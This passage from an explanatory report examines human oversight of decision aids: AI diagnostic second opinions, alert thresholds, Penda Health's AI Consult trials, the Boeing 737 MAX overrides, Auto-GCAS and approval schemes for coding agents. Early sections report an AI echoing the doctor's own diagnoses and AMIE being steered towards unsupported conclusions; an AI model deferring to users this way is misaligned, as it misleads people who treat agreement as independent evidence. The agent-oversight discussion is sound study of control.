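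An earlier trial used the same cases with an unmodified GPT-4 and found no significant benefit to doctors. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the structured collaboration. They may be right, but the two groups of doctors also differed in their experience with generative AI. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used it, compared with 8% in this one.

### When the AI copies the doctor

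The AI's second opinion was often not independent of the doctor's. The instructions required the system to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the text it received contained both. Everett and colleagues checked for copying in 29 encounters from each group, matched by case, by comparing the AI's list of diagnoses with the three that a doctor had reached unaided.

The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of encounters (14 of 29) when the AI had received the doctor's answers, and in 3% (1 of 29) when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covers only two of the six cases, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to attribute to chance.

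Copying matters because people treat agreement as evidence. Suppose that a doctor is right in 70% of cases and an AI in 80%, that their errors are unrelated, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. They will agree on the right answer in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases and on a wrong one in 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6%. An answer they share is therefore right about 99% of the time. If the AI instead repeats the doctor's answer in half of all cases, a shared answer is right only about 80% of the time, and nothing on the screen reveals the difference. (The figures are invented.)

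A designer can avoid most of this by running the model on the case before the user enters anything and hiding the result until the user has answered. The trial did not test this arrangement, and the user could still influence the model in the conversation that follows. Doctors in another study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, noticed that their follow-up questions could lead a diagnostic AI called AMIE towards conclusions that the evidence did not support.

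### Making users commit to an answer

The case for asking users to decide first is that early advice sways them towards agreeing with it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, showing them the AI's findings either at the start or after they had recorded a provisional decision. Those who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and found its advice less useful.

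*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the pull in pathology by comparing people's answers with and without AI advice. The measure is

weight of advice = (final answer − own answer) / (AI's answer − own answer).

On average, people in the study moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, a weight of 0.51. For example, someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI a weight of 0.5. People moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their answers better or worse, and they moved further under time pressure.

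Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

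In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of "cognitive forcing", their term for making people think before they accept an answer. Online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to give their own answer first, which they could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 people.

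| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced the harm from wrong advice, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did worse than people with no AI. The experiment found no significant difference among the three designs, including between answering first and waiting 30 seconds. People found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to like and trust least the ones that protected them most. The benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

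Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that people picked the right ingredient in about 72% of those questions when they saw the suggestion at once, and in about 67% with forcing. If forcing gains 19 points on questions the AI gets wrong and loses 5 on the rest, it improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. This is a rough calculation from one experiment with lay people, and a 5-point loss could be noise, but it suggests why asking the user first may bring little benefit with an accurate AI.

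Later work has found other drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much friction can increase mental load and make people perform worse. Users may also stick with an answer once they have committed to it. In the AMIE study, doctors wrote a list of diagnoses unaided and then revised it with the AI's help. They tended to stay close to their first list, which may partly explain why doctors using the AI did worse than the AI alone.

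Early advice may also influence decisions less in practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot from the notes of those who did not. The classifier did little better than guessing. The physicians evidently did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but the result could also mean that the chatbot had little influence, good or bad, on their decisions.

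Asking for the user's judgment before the AI gives its advice therefore makes most sense where the AI is often wrong, or where users need to keep practising the skill. The evidence for asking first is weak where the AI is clearly more accurate. Some new systems have no clear order of user judgment and AI advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a voice-based AI that makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, and it also reports a sign of overreliance.

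### Why fixed thresholds misfire

An aid that offers advice unasked needs a rule for when to do so. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as sounding an alarm when a patient's pulse goes above 120. But a patient whose pulse is normally 55 could be bleeding internally with a pulse of 110 and not trigger the alarm, while a feverish patient with a pulse of 115 could trigger it by sitting up in bed.

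A limit based on each patient's usual readings, or on the trend, would help with both. But it would still ignore what the user is doing. In principle, an interruption is worthwhile when

*p* × *b* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that something is wrong, *b* is the benefit of learning about it now and *c* is the cost of the interruption. A fixed threshold responds only to *p*, or to a rough substitute for it.

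Suppose *p* is 10% and an early warning would save an hour of treatment later. The expected saving is 6 minutes. If the nurse is updating charts and the interruption would delay her by 2 minutes, the alert should appear. If she is measuring out a drug and losing her place would delay her by 10 minutes, the alert should wait until she has finished. It can't wait for long, because *b* also changes. A warning about the wrong tablets is very useful before the patient leaves, but does little good once he has taken them.

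Silence can mislead too, as in the example of the critiquing aid that did not comment on a closed runway. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists several reasons why an AI might withhold advice, including its own uncertainty, the difficulty of the task and the low expected value of the advice.

### How false alerts pile up

Most alerts can be false when the condition is rare, as the ward example with 70% reliability showed. The same can happen with a more accurate system. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are seriously ill. It has a sensitivity of 80%, so it raises an alert for 80% of the ill patients, and a specificity of 90%, so it stays silent for 90% of the others.

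- True alerts: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- Missed patients: 20 − 16 = 4
- False alerts: 0.10 × 980 = 98

Of the 114 alerts, 16 are true, or about one in seven. If the system caught all 20 ill patients, that share would rise only to about one in six. The false alerts come from the 980 patients who are well, so specificity matters much more. At 99% specificity, there would be only about 10 false alerts, and more than half of all alerts would be true.

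Designers usually need a better model or better data to improve both figures at once. Otherwise, they can only move the threshold, which improves one figure and worsens the other. The rows below show three invented settings of the same system.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 75% | 19 | 245 | 1 in 14 |
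| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 1 in 7 |
| Strict | 60% | 97% | 12 | 29 | 3 in 10 |

The cautious setting would catch the most patients if staff checked every alert. But if each check takes five minutes, its 264 alerts take 22 hours, compared with less than three and a half hours for the strict setting. Staff who don't have that time will start to ignore alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. If nurses respond to 90% of the alerts under the strict setting but only half under the middle one, about 11 ill patients get attention under the strict setting and 8 under the middle one. Because a system that detects fewer ill patients can still get more of them attention, a buyer needs to know how staff respond to alerts as well as how accurate the alerts are.

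### How AI Consult decides when to appear

AI Consult is a decision aid used by Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of Penda's patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Penda worked out when AI Consult should give advice.

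In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to ask for help. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes a single button with a choice of four prompts, one of which produced several paragraphs of feedback. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, partly because asking interrupted the consultation. An aid that works only on request can also miss mistakes, because people who don't know they have made one have no particular reason to ask.

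The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. When the clinician fills in an important field, such as diagnosis or medications, and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to a language model. Like a critiquing aid, the model comments on what the clinician has written. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

- **Green:** no concerns. A tick appears.
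- **Yellow:** moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message.
- **Red:** a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can still leave the decision unchanged.

In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis omitted the anaemia, and the clinician added it.

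Penda first tried running the check when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. This was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. Another early design ran the check too soon. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the click triggered another check, even if the clinician was only halfway through writing the notes. The unfinished notes produced another red alert, and the cycle repeated.

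Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because a late answer would be of little use. Answers slowed down when many clinicians used the system at once, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. They also added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

Penda set the thresholds mainly by putting examples of each colour in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, produced a red alert because they affect every later decision. Penda was more lenient about gaps in the patient's history because acting on every alert about them, though the alerts were reasonable, would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too much. Penda also had to stop the system from alerting clinicians when a child's blood pressure was missing, since its clinics do not routinely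 measure it.

### The study of 39,849 visits

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians in 15 clinics and, with OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the aid, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, from March, clinicians with the aid made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The aid prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14.

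Showing alerts at the right moment did not by itself get clinicians to resolve more of them. In the first month, clinicians with the aid left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same rate as in the other group, for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the aid, coached people individually and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the aid and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance. Engineers were also fixing the software during that month, so coaching may not explain all of the later improvement.

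Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the aid, and did not fall in the other group. But clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoided alerts. The physicians on the panel saw only the notes, so a more complete record could have looked like better care. The panelists also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

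The colours gave some indication of diagnostic errors but were far from reliable. The panel found such errors in 46% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. A clinician who took the green tick as confirmation would have been wrong about one time in five, by the panel's standards. The error rate for tests did not differ by colour.

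Visits also took longer with AI Consult. The median was 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without, and the extra time was concentrated in visits with many alerts. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

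### The randomised trial

The next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, was designed to test whether the aid helped patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis this time, but three of the researchers worked at Penda, and two of those three held stock options in it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

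Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the aid and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the aid (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial found no significant difference.

The raw and adjusted results differ in direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw officers without the aid and 90 saw officers with it, while at another the numbers were 24 and 329. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where more patients saw officers with the aid, the raw comparison made the aid look worse than it was. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That fairly describes the best estimate, though the interval also includes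 a small increase.

The aid did improve the records. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the aid. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient. Prescribing rates for antibiotics and malaria drugs did not differ, but spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the aid.

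The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20% of these alerts fully and 57% partly, and did not follow the other 23%. The panel thought the officers' response was clinically justified in only 28% of cases.

### Why better decisions did not mean better outcomes

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whether or not the clinician makes good decisions. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Because there are so few failures to prevent, even a real improvement in care has only a small effect on overall outcomes.

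Suppose that treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients. Perhaps 12 of these failures have nothing to do with the clinician, because the patient could not afford the medicine or the illness was unusually stubborn. If the aid prevents 15% of the errors behind the other 8, it prevents about one failure, and the rate falls from 2.0% to 1.9%. (The split is invented.)

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one. On roughly the same assumptions, a trial would need more than 50,000 patients to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

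Penda's clinics may also have had less room to improve than clinics elsewhere, since they already had regular audits and feedback. Officers with and without the aid worked in the same buildings and could exchange ideas. The aid used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. A Penda clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home and the cold had cleared up, the visit would probably have counted as a success.

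Patients' own reports can also mislead. In the 2025 study by Korom and colleagues, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Patients seem to have been more satisfied when they left with the drugs they expected, so an aid that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could increase the share who seek care elsewhere.

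The randomised trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. The reviewers rated 42 of the 1,000 red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, though they attributed no serious adverse events to the aid. Fourteen patients in the group with the aid and 17 in the other group were hospitalised or died. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, which is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to almost a doubling.

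## Letting people redirect and overrule the system

A clinical officer who disagrees with a red alert from AI Consult can acknowledge it and carry on. Overruling a system is harder when the software acts by itself, or when its plan is so long that nobody has time to redo it by hand. Many systems offer only an off switch, which disables the useful automation along with the faulty part. Directability, meaning how easily users can change what the automation is doing, requires finer controls.

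### Five ways to redirect a system

Suppose a surgeon calls in sick and a hospital's software rearranges the next day's 30 operations. The manager sees a problem with the new schedule. She could switch the software off, but then she would have to reschedule all 30 patients herself. Five other controls would let her keep most of the new schedule.

| Control | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| Change the goal | Puts short waits for cancer patients ahead of keeping every theatre busy |
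| Add a fact | Enters that the ventilation in theatre 3 has failed |
| Set a limit | Forbids the software to move anyone who is already in hospital |
| Correct part of the plan | Moves one patient to the afternoon and keeps the rest of the list |
| Undo a step | Gives a patient back the slot that the software took away |

Giving the system a fact it lacks often achieves more than rejecting its answer. In the diversion example, a captain who knows that airport B has closed its runway can ignore the advice to land there. If the captain can also enter the closure, the software can work out the next best airport.

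Some steps cannot be fully undone because they have effects outside the software. The manager can restore a patient's slot, but she cannot unsend the message that told him to stay at home. Designers should therefore have the software wait for someone to confirm the plan before it takes such steps.

A correction also has to last. If the software recalculates the list every few minutes and moves the patient back to the morning, the manager has to keep making the same change. Christoffersen and Woods wrote that users should be able to redirect machines "fluently", which they can't do if they have to keep repeating a correction.

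### When overruling costs more than complying

Overruling a system usually takes more effort than accepting its output. The extra effort is worthwhile for the user only if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the system is wrong, *L* is what the user would lose by accepting a wrong output and *c* is the extra effort of overruling it.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a proposed slot is wrong, and that she would lose 20 minutes the next day if it were. Overruling it would then save her 2 minutes on average. If accepting takes one click, she will probably refuse when refusing takes 10 seconds, but accept when it means spending 3 minutes on a form. A hospital that demands a written reason for every override will discourage useful overrides as well as careless ones.

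The manager may also leave out harm to other people, such as a patient who fasts for an operation that cannot go ahead. This argument rests on arithmetic, and an experiment that varied only the effort of refusing would be better evidence. But a buyer can easily measure that effort by timing how long users take to accept an output and how long to change it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In both 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had a working override, but using it took increasing effort while they were trying to understand the problem. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

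The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), the engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than US rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Indonesia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) adds that MCAS made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

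The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose to measure the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Boeing first limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it to its limit.

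Boeing accepted a single sensor because it had rated an unintended activation as "major", one grade below "hazardous" and two below "catastrophic". For that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and fully correct the stabiliser. It checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the tests left out the other warnings a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one.

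In 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight manual and the list of differences from the older 737, and the FAA agreed. Boeing did not expect crews to encounter MCAS in normal operation. It also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. A warning that the two sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge. About 20% of airlines had, and Lion Air was not among them.

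### How MCAS kept coming back

Pilots could stop MCAS by using the electric trim switches on the control wheel. These switches also move the stabiliser, but using them reset the software. If the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but this did not work while MCAS was active.

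Pilots could stop MCAS for good only by switching off the stabiliser's motor, using two switches located between them. Boeing expected crews to recognise the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", for which they had a memorised procedure. But a runaway stabiliser usually moves continuously, while this one kept stopping and starting. The crews also had to deal with false stall warnings and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

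The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610 had the same fault on its previous flight. A newly fitted sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the captain switched off the stabiliser motor after 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so the crew switched it off again and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. The captain's written report mentioned the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but not the stabiliser problem or that the crew had switched off the motor.

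The next crew therefore didn't know the fact that would have helped them most. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept countering it while the first officer looked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. Then the captain handed over control without saying how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. Like the autopilots in Norman's cases, the captain had been compensating for a fault without alerting the person who would have to take over.

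After this crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell crews how to respond. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but only after MCAS had activated twice, and the aircraft was still out of balance. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* notes that this left the pilots with only a hand-operated wheel for moving the stabiliser. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air kept them from turning the wheel, according to Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*. They switched the motor back on and made a brief correction, but five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

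The switches that disabled the faulty software also disabled the powered control that the pilots needed to undo its effects. The US investigators pointed out that the procedure called for using the electric trim before switching off the motor, and that the crew had made little use of the trim. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the departure from procedure to stress. In the Lion Air case, KNKT also found faults in maintenance, training and crew coordination, but it concluded that the design should not have allowed the situation to arise.

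### What changed afterwards

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 after Boeing had made several changes:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates once for each steep angle the sensors detect, and the pilots' trim switches no longer reset it.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.
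- The warning that the sensors disagree works on every MAX.
- Pilots have eight new or revised procedures and must complete training that covers MCAS.

The first three changes make it less urgent for pilots to understand a fault, and the last two help them understand it. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This is a stronger requirement than providing an override, and it suits any system whose users may need several minutes to work out what is wrong.

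### When the machine should act first

People don't always have time to approve an action. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter, often because the pilot has become disoriented or unconscious. Air Force Magazine reported around 2015 that engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, and conscious pilots often thought the warnings came too early and ignored them or switched them off.

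The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, or Auto-GCAS, in September 2014. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up now and compares it with the highest ground ahead. If the two are about to meet, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

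In test flights, pilots did not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground. The designers set the system to wait until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for most pilots to save themselves but early enough for the computer. By then a pilot who is still diving has almost certainly made a mistake, so the system rarely interferes with a deliberate manoeuvre.

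The paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This sounds backwards, but a system that pilots have switched off saves nobody. If a cautious version could prevent 98% of crashes but half the pilots disabled it, it would prevent 49%. A version that could prevent only 90% would do much better if everyone left it on. (These figures are invented.)

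Auto-GCAS intervenes without the pilot's permission, but it gives notice first. Arrow-shaped marks move towards each other on the pilot's display as the intervention approaches, and a warning sounds before it starts. Pilots can disable the system or add their own control input to its recovery. The first pilot it saved also pulled back on the stick, reached 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

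The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one count may be later than the other. Both organisations have an interest in the system, and counting a save requires a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done. But some cases leave little doubt. Air Combat Command describes a student who passed out in a dive and was, by his instructor's estimate, less than four seconds from death before the F-16 righted itself and climbed. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but the number of saves cannot confirm this claim about its capability.

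Stability control in cars is justified in much the same way. The user cannot act in time, and there is no real disagreement about the goal, since nobody wants to skid off the road or hit the ground. The intervention is brief, and an unnecessary one usually does little harm. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS met only one of these conditions, in that each activation was brief. The crew was conscious and had several minutes, the aircraft needed to climb, and the unnecessary interventions were fatal.

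### Agents that carry out many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, which it chooses itself, using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. Most of these steps are less well defined than a pull-up and less urgent, so users usually have time to redirect the agent. But it takes too many steps for anyone to check them all.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow booking page. The agent first writes a six-line plan. The developer deletes the line about rearranging the database, because another team depends on it, and approves the rest. This takes her a minute and could save a day of repairs. But the agent wrote the plan before it examined all the code, so it may later find that the plan will not work. Approval should therefore cover only the steps in the plan, and the agent should stop and ask before it does something substantially different.

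The system also needs stopping points before steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, spending money or sending messages to customers. For ordinary edits, saving a copy of the code before each change is usually enough, because the developer can undo a mistake when she finds it.

Permissions limit what the agent can do even when nobody is watching. If the agent has no password for the live database, it cannot delete customers' bookings through a misunderstanding. Like the limit on the revised MCAS, this keeps safety from depending on a person reacting quickly. The limit must be in the surrounding system, because a written instruction to leave the database alone only works if the agent follows it.

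Asking a person to approve every action can catch fewer harmful ones than asking about only the riskiest. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent takes 200 actions a day and a developer spends 15 seconds approving each. This takes her 50 minutes, and after approving 150 harmless actions she will probably stop reading closely. Suppose she catches 30% of the harmful actions this way. If the agent asked about only the 10 riskiest actions, she could study each for a minute. If those 10 included 90% of the harmful actions and she caught 80% of the harmful ones she studied, she would catch 72% of the total in 10 minutes. The 10% of harmful actions outside that group would get no review, so the agent also needs limits on its permissions.

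*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy by Baum and Laux to argue that a person who must approve every output is part of the process that produces it, and that approval provides no oversight if it becomes routine. The taxonomy separates watching a system live, reviewing its records afterwards and setting limits in advance. Faas and colleagues expect the last two to become more common as agents do more, but note that researchers have not yet studied setting limits in advance empirically.

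Research on developers gives some reason to worry about the work that automation leaves to people. Faas and colleagues cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues with developers who oversee software agents, which mainly found harm to the developers' sense of mastery and autonomy. They also cite a 2026 study of developers' workflows by Chen and colleagues among the studies in which automation condensed and intensified work that it was expected to lighten. These findings do not show which approval scheme catches the most harmful actions.

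### How often people had to step in

Software companies have long used simpler automation to restart failed programs and share traffic between servers. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) reported that people had to intervene in 75% of incidents involving automation.

Nash searched a collection of more than 10,000 incident reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "alerted". She narrowed the 459 results to 189 and sorted them by automation's role, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it or hindering the repair. In a random sample of 189 reports, the 75% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

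Which faults get reported affects the results more than chance does. Engineers seldom write a report when automation fixes a fault in two seconds. Suppose software repairs 9,900 of 10,000 faults unaided, the other 100 become incidents, and people must step in for 75 of those. The reports would show that people intervened in 75% of incidents, although they were needed for fewer than 1% of faults. The keyword search would also miss reports that described automation in other words.

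The study therefore provides little evidence about how often automation fails, and it did not examine AI agents. It does suggest that once a failure is serious enough for someone to write it up, people usually have to help end it. They need controls that still work at that point. For example, a program that automatically restores old settings could keep undoing an engineer's repair, much as MCAS kept undoing the pilots' corrections.

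### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

Faas and colleagues studied what happens when people can correct a system only after it has acted. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI assistant to work on exercises. Each week the tutors read some of the anonymised conversations and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

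The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but described the task as repetitive and "like a chore". Their main complaint in the first workshop was that they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them change what students saw.

In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes. Five let tutors choose conversations with a filter, save them for later, discuss them with other tutors, send messages to students and receive comments on their own reviews. For the sixth, the researchers used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, so that it would give shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

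The tutors most valued the filter and the discussions with colleagues. Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight and stayed the same for the other. The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, because a single revision did not show them what any particular comment had achieved. One tutor began correcting the AI's individual errors through the messages meant for students. People may misuse a control in this way when the system lacks the one they need.

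Eight tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, which is too little evidence to show that these changes would help elsewhere. The study also did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, which would have been difficult because they disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One tutor noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can resolve this, and that the teaching team or the provider has to decide how the assistant should behave.

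## Testing people and the system together

The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues disagreed about what counted as a mistake, but in many other jobs the right answer is eventually known, for example from a biopsy. A buyer can then measure joint performance, the quality of the decisions that user and aid reach together, and compare it with how well each decides alone.

Developers more often measure the accuracy of the aid by itself. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. That accuracy may not hold for the buyer's own cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model, already in use in hospitals, that scored only 0.63 when outside researchers checked it. The score measures how often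 the model ranks a patient with sepsis above a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Even when the accuracy figure is right, users may reject the aid's correct answers and accept its wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of joint performance

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, *r* the share of its right answers that users wrongly reject, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that they correct. Then

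joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and its users reject 5% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. Joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 88.5%, which is lower than the aid's accuracy alone. In 1,000 cases, the users repair 30 of the aid's 100 errors but spoil 45 of its 900 right answers. To add anything, they would have to correct more than 45% of its errors. In general, users improve on the aid only if

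*c* > *ar* / (1 − *a*).

This threshold rises steeply as aids improve. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, users who reject 5% of its right answers must correct more than 95% of its errors to do better than the aid alone. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, even users who correct every error do better than the aid alone only if they reject less than about 1% of its right answers.

If these users are right only 80% of the time without help, the aid still raises their accuracy to 88.5%. A hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge would compare those two figures and would probably want the aid.

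A single total also hides how users behave. Users who reject 2% of right answers and correct 3% of wrong ones also reach 88.5%, though they hardly check anything. The first group needs help recognising when the aid is right, while the second needs a reason to check its answers. A test should therefore report *r* and *c* separately.

### Planting errors in a cockpit aid

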